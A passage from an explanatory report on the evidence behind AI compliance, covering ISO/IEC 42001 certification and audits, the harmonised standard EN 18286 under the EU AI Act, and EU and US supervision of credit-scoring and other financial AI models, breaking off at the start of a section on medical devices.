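Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard contain the requirements. Under clause 4, the vendor defines the scope of its management system, meaning the activities, products and sites it covers. The vendor has to consider what banks, applicants and regulators expect, but it can still leave a product out. All the later evidence concerns only what is in scope.

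Clause 5 calls for an AI policy and clear responsibilities, and clause 6 for a risk assessment. The vendor identifies risks to its own AI objectives, considers what each one could do to the company, individuals and society, estimates how likely each one is, and compares the result with criteria it has chosen. The error with parental leave might appear in the risk register as "unlikely" and "moderate". Clause 8 requires the vendor to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, so a register with only one date suggests that the vendor may not have done so.

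The vendor then decides how to treat the risks. It selects controls and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. It justifies each choice in the statement of applicability. For example, the vendor might exclude the control on suppliers because it writes all its own software, even though it buys loan data from a credit bureau. A bank could quickly spot this mistake in the statement, but not in the certificate.

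Management must also approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. This approval is one of the more useful records, because it shows who knew about a risk and accepted it.

A separate AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. For the credit-scoring tool, it should consider what happens to a family that loses a flat because of a wrongful refusal. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out such an assessment and what to record, including the system's purpose, data and model, the people it affects, and its benefits and harms. The vendor may use another method, but it must take the results into account in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of harm that would stop the launch.

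Clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews. The internal auditors can be employees, as long as they are impartial, so the head of the scoring team should not audit that team. Top management reviews the audit results, the monitoring data and any unresolved problems. Under clause 10, the vendor must correct each nonconformity and deal with its cause. If internal audits have found no nonconformities in three years, the company may be excellent, but more often it probably means that the audits were not thorough.

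### The Annex A controls

| Group | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, a way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing resources and staff skills |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Process, records, effects on people and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Objectives, requirements, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
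| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User documentation, reports of adverse effects, incident notices |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use, objectives, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

The control on testing, A.6.2.4, requires the vendor to define and document how it verifies and validates a system, and to specify criteria. An auditor would ask for the test plan, the criteria and the report. If the vendor had set a 15% limit on wrongful refusals and measured 14%, the records would satisfy the control, since the standard has no maximum of its own.

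Under A.6.2.8, the vendor decides at which stages of the life cycle its systems keep event logs, but they must keep them at least while in use. The accompanying guidance suggests recording when someone uses the system, the data it processes and any outputs outside the intended range. It gives no fixed retention period, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months. A vendor could therefore delete its logs after 30 days under its own retention policy and keep its certificate.

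The five data controls cover much of the same ground as Article 10 of the Act. The vendor documents where its data came from, how it selected and prepared them, and what quality they need. It must also make sure that the data meet those quality requirements. If it requires that no more than 2% of income fields are blank, the auditor can ask for the count. Under these controls, the data must include enough self-employed people only if the vendor made that a requirement.

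### How certification works

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents, check the scope and judge whether the vendor is ready. In stage 2, usually some weeks later, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. For example, they might choose a recent version of the scoring tool and follow it from the risk register through the test report to the person who approved its release.

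If the auditors find a major nonconformity, such as the lack of any internal audit, the vendor must correct it before getting the certificate. For a minor one, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certification body does smaller surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit before the certificate expires in the third.

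Auditors work from samples, and a sample can easily miss a gap. Suppose that 4 of the vendor's 40 systems have no impact assessment, and that the stage 2 auditors pick five systems at random. The chance that they pick none of the four is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 57%.

If each surveillance audit covers another three systems at random, the chance that all three audits miss the gap is still about 30%. Auditors often choose the riskiest systems instead, which can improve on this. The sample would then probably include a credit-scoring tool, but it might never include an internal tool for sorting invoices.

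Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK or COFRAC in France, supervise certifiers partly by watching their auditors at work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers and bars them from advising a client on the management system they will audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. It requires audit teams to understand AI technology, its risks and impact assessment, and certifiers to allow enough audit time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work.

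Certifiers had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for more than a year by then. A certificate from early 2025 can run until early 2028, so a buyer may still come across one whose initial audit predates the AI-specific rules. Some certifiers have no accreditation, so no outside body has checked their work, but their certificates can look much the same as accredited ones.

### Reading a certificate

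A bank considering the scoring tool might receive a certificate like this invented one:

| Entry | Wording | What the bank should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The vendor's German company | A Portuguese subsidiary develops the scoring tool |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | This is the AI standard, not ISO/IEC 27001 on information security |
| Scope | Development and operation of AI assistants for customer service | Credit scoring is missing |
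| Site | Munich | The scoring team works in Lisbon |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3, May 2027 | The bank can ask for this version |
| Certifier | Name and accreditation mark | The accreditation body's website shows whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Dates | June 2027 to June 2030 | The certifier can confirm that the certificate is still valid |

The vendor's sales staff can truthfully say that the company is certified. But the auditors had no reason to look at the scoring tool, so the certificate is almost worthless for this purchase. It shows only that part of the company can run a management system.

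A wider scope, such as "development of AI software", would be better but could still have exclusions that the wording does not show. The bank should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the scope includes the scoring tool, and request the statement of applicability and the tool's impact assessment. It should also ask for the test results, because the certificate does not include an error rate, whatever its scope.

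### How reliable compliance certificates are

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence on whether certified companies have safer AI, but research on other audits suggests what can go wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

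For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Accredited certifiers work under stricter supervision than Gujarat's auditors did, so the effect may well be smaller for ISO/IEC 42001. But the companies they audit also choose and pay them.

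An honest audit can also miss a dangerous product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German body TÜV Rheinland was assessing its quality system. The auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced audits for many medical devices, but ISO/IEC 42001 audits are normally announced.

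In March 2026 an anonymous author on the newsletter platform Substack accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for compliance audits, of giving customers evidence of board meetings and tests that had never taken place. The author also alleged that draft reports contained the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that most customers used a few audit firms that approved whatever they received. The allegations mainly concerned security and privacy compliance, including SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a service company's controls.

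Delve called the post misleading. It said that it provides an automation platform, that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also denied supplying ready-made evidence and said it offers templates to help customers document their processes, as other compliance companies do.

An anonymous post is weak evidence about what Delve did, but even Delve's own account leaves a risk that buyers should take seriously. A template for board minutes saves time if the board meets, but a busy customer could sign it unchanged and create a false record. A good auditor would ask a director what the board discussed. A bank can make a similar check by asking its vendor for a record that is hard to produce from a template, such as one describing a nonconformity in the scoring tool, its cause and the test that confirmed the correction.

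### What a presumption of conformity grants

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, however good the audit was. That presumption comes mainly from harmonised standards, though common specifications adopted by the European Commission also carry it. After the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a harmonised standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A harmonised standard gives no presumption without that citation, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the JRC, the Commission's research centre.

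In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. In practice, an authority has to show what is wrong, and the provider does not have to prove from scratch that its approach is adequate. This presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only if the provider follows the standard. An authority can still challenge the presumption with evidence, and under the Act it can require action on a compliant system that turns out to be dangerous.

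Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can choose its own methods, but must then explain in the technical documentation how they meet the requirements.

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard written for the AI Act. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act. One obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose which Annex A controls to apply, and a harmonised standard cannot leave such choices to the provider's discretion.

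| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Responsible management of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Whose risks count | The organisation's, along with effects on people and society | Those of people whose health, safety or rights the system could harm, and risks to property and the environment |
| Scope | Whatever the organisation chooses | The provider defines it, but Article 17 applies to every high-risk system |
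| Controls | The organisation selects them and justifies exclusions | The provider must meet all applicable requirements |
| Who assesses it | A certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate | Usually the provider itself; a notified body for some biometric systems |
| What the law grants | Nothing under the AI Act; possibly a defence in Texas | A presumption of conformity for what the standard covers |

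The two standards differ in whose risks count because they define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which the organisation assesses in relation to its objectives, so losing a large customer can be an AI risk. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, so losing a customer does not count.

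For risks to fundamental rights, the draft also specifies what makes a harm severe, including how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and whether it affects children or others at particular risk. A vendor could still rate the error with parental leave as "moderate", but it would have to consider the several hundred women affected, not just the few who complained. To check controls on such risks, the draft suggests but does not require consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions or asking independent experts.

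CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the same draft, also uses "quality" in an unusual sense, equating it with compliance with all the requirements that the Act imposes on providers. A scoring tool that satisfies every bank using it would still lack quality in this sense if its provider failed to meet any of those requirements.

A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse its procedures for internal audits, staff competence and document control. An annex to the draft matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor would mainly have to add what the Act specifically requires: a strategy for regulatory compliance, a plan for monitoring after sale, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and rules for deciding when a change is a substantial modification.

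The vendor of a credit-scoring tool can declare that it follows EN 18286 without any outside check, a weakness that ISO/IEC 42001 certification avoids. The vendor could hire a certifier, but the presumption of conformity depends on following the standard, so the certificate would reassure customers but give the vendor no further legal protection.

### Whether the standard counts yet, and for which articles

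EN 18286 now has the legal status required for a presumption of conformity, but sources disagree about that status, mainly because some are out of date. The iTeh catalogue lists the standard as "Not Harmonized" as of June 2026. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to cite it later that year. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

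It is harder to say which articles the presumption covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. Smith describes Article 17 as the target of EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* and the British standards body BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) single out the same article. CEN-CENELEC's approval notice could give the impression that the standard covers most of Articles 9 to 15, because it mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

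The draft supports the narrower reading because it tells providers to select other harmonised standards, common specifications or technical solutions to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A vendor that follows EN 18286 will therefore have a procedure for testing its tool, but no presumption that the tests are good enough or that the tool is accurate.

Even the presumption for Article 17 is less certain than most commentary suggests. In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes Article 40 of the Act as giving a presumption for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. On a strict reading, a standard on quality management would therefore give no presumption. The Commission evidently takes a different view, since it requested the standard and cited it. An authority would find it awkward to penalise a vendor for following such a standard, but only the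 Court of Justice could settle the question.

### The remaining standards

The standards that would say more about the AI systems themselves are not finished. CEN and CENELEC are working on these:

| Subject | Draft standard | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 on logging | 12 to 14 |
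| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October 2026 that EN 18286 was the only one of the Commission's requested standards to have been published. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It points providers of those models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

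In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved about working methods and who may take part. He sees a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC are also planning an overview of how the standards fit together, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*.

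These committees are also turning a law on fundamental rights into technical rules largely out of public view, which gives critics a further reason for concern. The public consultation on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations on the committee, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. These organisations can comment, but national standards bodies do the voting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness on 27 November 2026.

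More openness could slow the work further, and the vendor has only a year before the high-risk rules apply. It can set up its quality management system under EN 18286 now, but waiting for the other standards before deciding how to test its tool would be unwise. If it sets its thresholds, keeps dated test plans and records its reasons, it can check its testing against the final standards later. It may have to repeat some tests if those standards set stricter criteria for accuracy or bias, but that is still easier than starting to test in the autumn of 2027.

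## What banks and insurers must show

The vendor of the credit-scoring tool is still waiting for harmonised standards, but the bank that uses the tool already has a supervisor asking about its models. Banks and insurers relied on statistical models long before the AI Act. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works to make bank supervision consistent, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it.

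A financial firm can therefore build much of its safety evidence from records it already keeps. But it usually keeps them to protect itself from losses, so they may not show when a tool treats applicants badly at little cost to the firm.

### The financial uses on the high-risk list

For banks and insurers, the most important uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that life and health pricing is the only insurance-specific use on the list. Other insurance AI, such as a tool for settling car claims, remains subject to insurance law.

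The list covers only natural persons, so it includes a model that scores a self-employed plumber borrowing in her own name but not one that scores a limited company for an overdraft. A recital also excludes models that calculate how much capital a bank or insurer must hold against losses. Many banks use a single estimate of a borrower's chance of default both to calculate capital and to decide on the loan. The exclusion probably doesn't cover their models, since the lending decision is a listed use whatever else the model does.

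### What existing governance rules can replace

The Act lets financial firms meet some of its duties through rules they already follow:

| Duty under the AI Act | What the firm may rely on | What it still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system, if the firm is the provider | Internal governance rules in financial law | Risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting under the Act |
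| Keeping technical documentation and logs | The files that financial law already requires | The contents that the AI Act prescribes |
| Monitoring a system in use, if the firm is the deployer | Internal governance rules in financial law | Warnings to the provider and the authorities, and suspension of a system that presents a risk |
| Reporting serious incidents, if the firm is the provider | Equivalent reporting duties in other EU law, where they exist | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

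These provisions mainly save firms from running two sets of procedures. A bank that builds its own lending model must still test it against thresholds set in advance, examine the data for bias and write the same technical file as a vendor would.

Before they first use a system for one of the two listed purposes, banks and insurers must also assess its impact on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Most private deployers do not have this duty. The assessment describes how and how often the firm will use the system, which groups it could affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the firm will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A bank cannot copy all this from the vendor's manual, because the vendor does not know who applies to that bank or how it handles complaints.

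The EBA has compared the Act with banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. It found no contradiction between them, as Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports. In the EBA's view, a deployer's duties to monitor, keep logs and report incidents complement three sets of existing duties:

- to identify, manage, monitor and report risks, under the Capital Requirements Directive;
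- to keep records, under the Capital Requirements Regulation and the second Payment Services Directive;
- to report major incidents involving information technology, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

These existing duties might not reveal the faulty update that wrongly refused several hundred applicants on parental leave. The bank's risk reports might not show the error, because a few hundred missing loans barely change its loan book. The bank might not report a major incident under DORA either, since the tool stayed online and nobody stole any data. Under the AI Act, however, it must inform the vendor and the authority. The EBA's comparison is a good guide to which procedures a bank can reuse, but it does not show that the existing files are sufficient.

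The same national supervisor will often look at both kinds of problem, since it normally enforces the AI Act as well. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. For the largest banks in the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises financial soundness, while a national authority enforces the AI Act and should pass on anything relevant to the ECB's work. Linklaters reports that the ECB will keep monitoring how banks use AI, focusing on governance and risk management. A large bank may therefore have to explain the same lending model to two authorities, which could disagree about how serious an error is.

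### EIOPA's opinion on other insurance AI

Annex III leaves out most insurance AI, so the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, explained what existing law requires of these systems. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) applies to systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, such as those that price car or home insurance. According to William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems*, the opinion adds no new requirements. It interprets laws that already bind insurers, including Solvency II, which covers their capital and governance, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which covers how they sell insurance.

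EIOPA (2025) covers much the same subjects as the AI Act: risk management, fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But it presents its approach as risk-based and proportionate, so an insurer can do much less for a tool that sorts incoming emails than for one that sets premiums. EIOPA wrote the opinion for national supervisors, who will use it when they ask insurers about their systems.

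Fairness is probably the hardest of these subjects to document. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) points out that common fairness metrics can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that a premium should reflect the expected cost of a customer's claims. Suppose burglaries cost a home insurer €300 a year per customer in one district and €200 in another. The districts have the same number of customers, and an ethnic minority lives mostly in the first. Premiums based on cost will be higher on average for the minority. If the insurer charges everyone €250, average premiums are equal, but customers in the safer district pay €50 more than their claims cost.

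Testing cannot determine which kind of fairness the insurer should choose, so the insurer should record its choice and the reasons. The supervisor also needs the burglary figures to tell whether higher premiums reflect a real risk or the model is using the postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

### The American guidance on model risk

American banks produce most of their evidence about lending models through model risk management, in which they validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

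In the accompanying Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook, a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Examiners of lending models now work from a more general text.

The agencies advise banks to put more work into models that matter more. A model's materiality depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for. The scoring tool that handles 2,000 applications a day would rank high, and a model that forecasts demand for cash at one branch would rank low. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important.

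To validate a material model, the bank examines whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, compares the model's predictions with what happened, and keeps checking as conditions change. Suppose the tool gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expects 80 defaults. If that estimate is accurate and the defaults are independent, the number should usually fall between about 62 and 98. If there are 110, the bank should find out whether the model has deteriorated or a recession has begun, and may have to recalibrate the model in either case.

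The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Banks normally validate a model before using it. If they urgently need it sooner, they should tell users about its limits and restrict or closely monitor its use.

These principles also apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code or data secret, but the bank should still try to understand the design, the development data and the performance, and check the results itself. The American guidance goes further here than the AI Act, which does not require a deployer to test the tool it buys.

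The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If the tool refuses someone who would have repaid, the interest the bank loses counts. Harm to the applicant counts only if it costs the bank money, such as through a lawsuit. Comparing predictions with outcomes also does little to reveal mistaken refusals, since it covers only the people who received loans.

### How far the guidance binds a bank

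The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also matter to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models, such as one with $4 billion in assets that makes online loans nationwide for several technology companies.

The agencies say that even for a large bank, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from the past, since examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. But in a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation that the guidance recommends, but can call it an unsafe practice to lend heavily based on a model nobody has checked.

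The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their own governance practices. They also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI. The guidance still covers other AI models, including most credit-scoring tools.

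Many lending systems combine the two kinds of model. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their income to a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. If the language model misreads one statement in 200, a lender with 2,000 applicants a day would score ten of them on the wrong income, even though the scoring model might pass every test on correct data. The agencies treat the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so a careful validator would test the two models together.

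### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published a document that deals mainly with the excluded systems on 4 November 2026, as Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The document helps the OCC's examiners evaluate how banks use Super Intelligence (SI), as federal agencies now call AI, in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars and places two of the components under two pillars each:

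| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
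| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to collect loan documents, ask applicants for missing payslips and recommend a decision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what the bank might record before deployment: what the agent is for and not for, who may start it, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. An examiner can then check a statement in the record, such as "the agent may not send refusals", against the agent's actual permissions.

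The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a loan officer approves each recommendation before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. The second form requires evidence that the person can intervene in time. For example, a supervisor who checks a dashboard every hour cannot stop an agent that sends 600 refusals in a minute.

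The bank may monitor rare events as well as average performance. An average error rate does not show whether the agent asked for the wrong payslip or sent someone's bank statements to a stranger.

The OCC also gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the possible consequences, how much the bank lets the system decide or do, and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that summarises loan files for an officer would probably rank below one that recommends decisions, and an agent that sends refusals without review would rank highest.

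An American bank can therefore lower a tool's tier by having an officer check every decision, but the same tool remains high-risk under the AI Act.

### What a bank can infer from it

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says its framework creates no expectations for banks. They need not use it to assess their own super intelligence (SI), treat SI as a separate category of risk or set a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC still expects banks' activities to be safe, sound and lawful.

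A bank would still be unwise to ignore the document, since it shows which questions its examiner may ask. Morrison Foerster draws much the same conclusion. But the bank cannot infer from it which answers are good enough. The OCC writes mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the framework's general principles include no maximum error rate for a lending agent. A bank with records for all sixteen components could still face criticism if its agent harms customers. If a bank uses SI only to draft memos, it might avoid criticism even with few records.

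Suppose an examiner asks when the bank last tested its lending agent, and the bank has no record of any test. Under an OCC rule, examiners cannot issue a formal criticism for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance, but they may refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. The examiner could therefore find it unsafe to let an untested agent refuse loans. It is less clear whether the examiner could cite the November framework to support that finding, because the OCC says the framework sets no expectations.

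Banks have some reason to suspect that the questions will become requirements, as the 2011 guidance did. But the agencies have now written the limits into their documents, and a bank can quote them to an examiner who exceeds them. A sensible bank would prepare thorough answers for systems that can refuse loans or move money, and short answers for the rest.

State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This material is a better guide for state-chartered banks than the OCC's.

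### The financial version of the NIST framework

A bank that wants a list written for its sector can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. Financial regulators and industry representatives developed it together, and *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as an adaptation of the NIST framework to the financial sector's operations, regulation and consumer protection rules. The Treasury also published a glossary of AI terms, because banks, regulators and vendors had been using the same words differently.

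The financial version has 230 control objectives (statements of what a firm's controls should achieve), compared with 72 subcategories in the NIST framework. The financial version takes into account how far a firm has adopted AI, so a community bank with one chatbot does not have to start with the same list as a bank that uses AI throughout its lending. Both frameworks are voluntary.

The monitoring of a system in use, which NIST includes under Measure, illustrates the evidence that such an objective calls for. For the lending tool, the bank could keep this chain of records:

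1. The monitoring plan says that loan officers should overturn no more than 5% of the tool's refusals of self-employed applicants, and names the person responsible.
2. The report for March shows that they overturned 7%.
3. An alert shows that the person responsible learned of this on 2 April.
4. A signed decision sends all such refusals to a senior officer until the vendor has corrected the tool.
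5. A test of the corrected version shows 4%.

With only the plan, the bank can show that it designed a control, but not that anyone used it. An auditor would learn more from the 7% figure and the bank's response to it than from a year of reports with no exceptions. However, the bank set the 5% limit itself, and an examiner could reasonably ask why it didn't choose 2%.

### Two examiners, one lending model

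Suppose a bank with more than $30 billion in assets lends in Germany and Ohio and buys the same conventional scoring tool for both. In early 2028, an examiner from the German market surveillance authority and one from the OCC each ask about it. The OCC examiner would start from the April guidance rather than the November framework because the tool is neither generative nor agentic.

| Subject | German examiner | American examiner |
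|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the tool meet the AI Act, and does the bank follow the instructions for use? | Does the bank manage the model soundly, given how much depends on it? |
| Harm | Damage to applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights | Financial loss to the bank, and separately any breach of lending law |
| Testing | The vendor's dated test plan, thresholds and results | The bank's own validation of the vendor's tool |
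| Performance in use | Declared accuracy against results, including results for particular groups | Predicted defaults against actual defaults |
| People | Whether clerks have the training and authority to override the score | Whether independent experts challenge the model and users know its limits |
| A refused applicant | An explanation of the tool's role in the decision | The specific reasons for the refusal |
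| If the answers are poor | Orders to correct or withdraw the tool, and fines | Supervisory action for unsafe practices or violations of law |

The German examiner would get much of the test evidence from the vendor, which has to keep it, while the American examiner would ask the bank for it. A bank that relied entirely on the vendor's declaration could therefore satisfy the German examiner on many questions but do badly with the American examiner.

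The two would differ most over an error that hurts a few people and costs the bank little. If the tool wrongly refuses one applicant on parental leave each day and the bank earns $500 on an average loan, the bank loses about $180,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the around $255 million it earns from 1,400 approvals a day, so the loss is negligible as model risk. In Germany, the harm to those 365 people matters regardless of the bank's profit, and the vendor is required to have judged the remaining risk to them acceptable.

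In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as sex and requires them to give reasons for a refusal. An applicant on leave who was refused as "unemployed" could dispute that reason as false. But in July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which means worse results for a group under a rule that appears neutral. An OCC examiner could still act on finding that the bank deliberately refused women, but would have little reason to ask for refusal rates by sex.

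The bank could use one validation report for both examiners if it adds results by group for Germany. It should also record who chose the maximum rate of wrongful refusals and why, since the American guidance sets no such limit either.

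## What medical device makers and hospitals must show

Software that reads medical images falls under the AI Act because it is a medical device, whereas a bank's scoring tool falls under it because of what the bank uses it for. Device law already requires the software's maker to show that it works on patients. In the EU, this law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood.

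Suppose a hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year buys software that looks for collapsed lungs on them. The company that sells the software has to show that it works for the patients it is meant for, but that does not establish that it works for this hospital's patients, with its scanners and staff.

### When diagnostic software is high-risk

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, published its answers on how the two sets of rules fit together in June 2025, jointly with the board that coordinates national AI authorities. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) is not binding, but notified bodies and authorities are likely to follow it. It ties high-risk status to whether a notified body has to assess the device:

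| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I, unless sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| MDR Class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR Class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR Class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a hospital makes and uses only in-house, under the conditions of Article 5(5) | No | No |

The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so the X-ray software is high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act relies on a device's MDR class without changing it, so any change to the MDR's classes also changes which devices are high-risk.

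If the hospital wrote the same software itself, it would avoid both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk requirements. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a hospital's own developers can make the same mistakes as a company's. The MDCG acknowledges the risks and has promised further guidance. In-house software for emergency triage may still be high-risk, because Annex III lists that use separately.

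### One assessment for two laws

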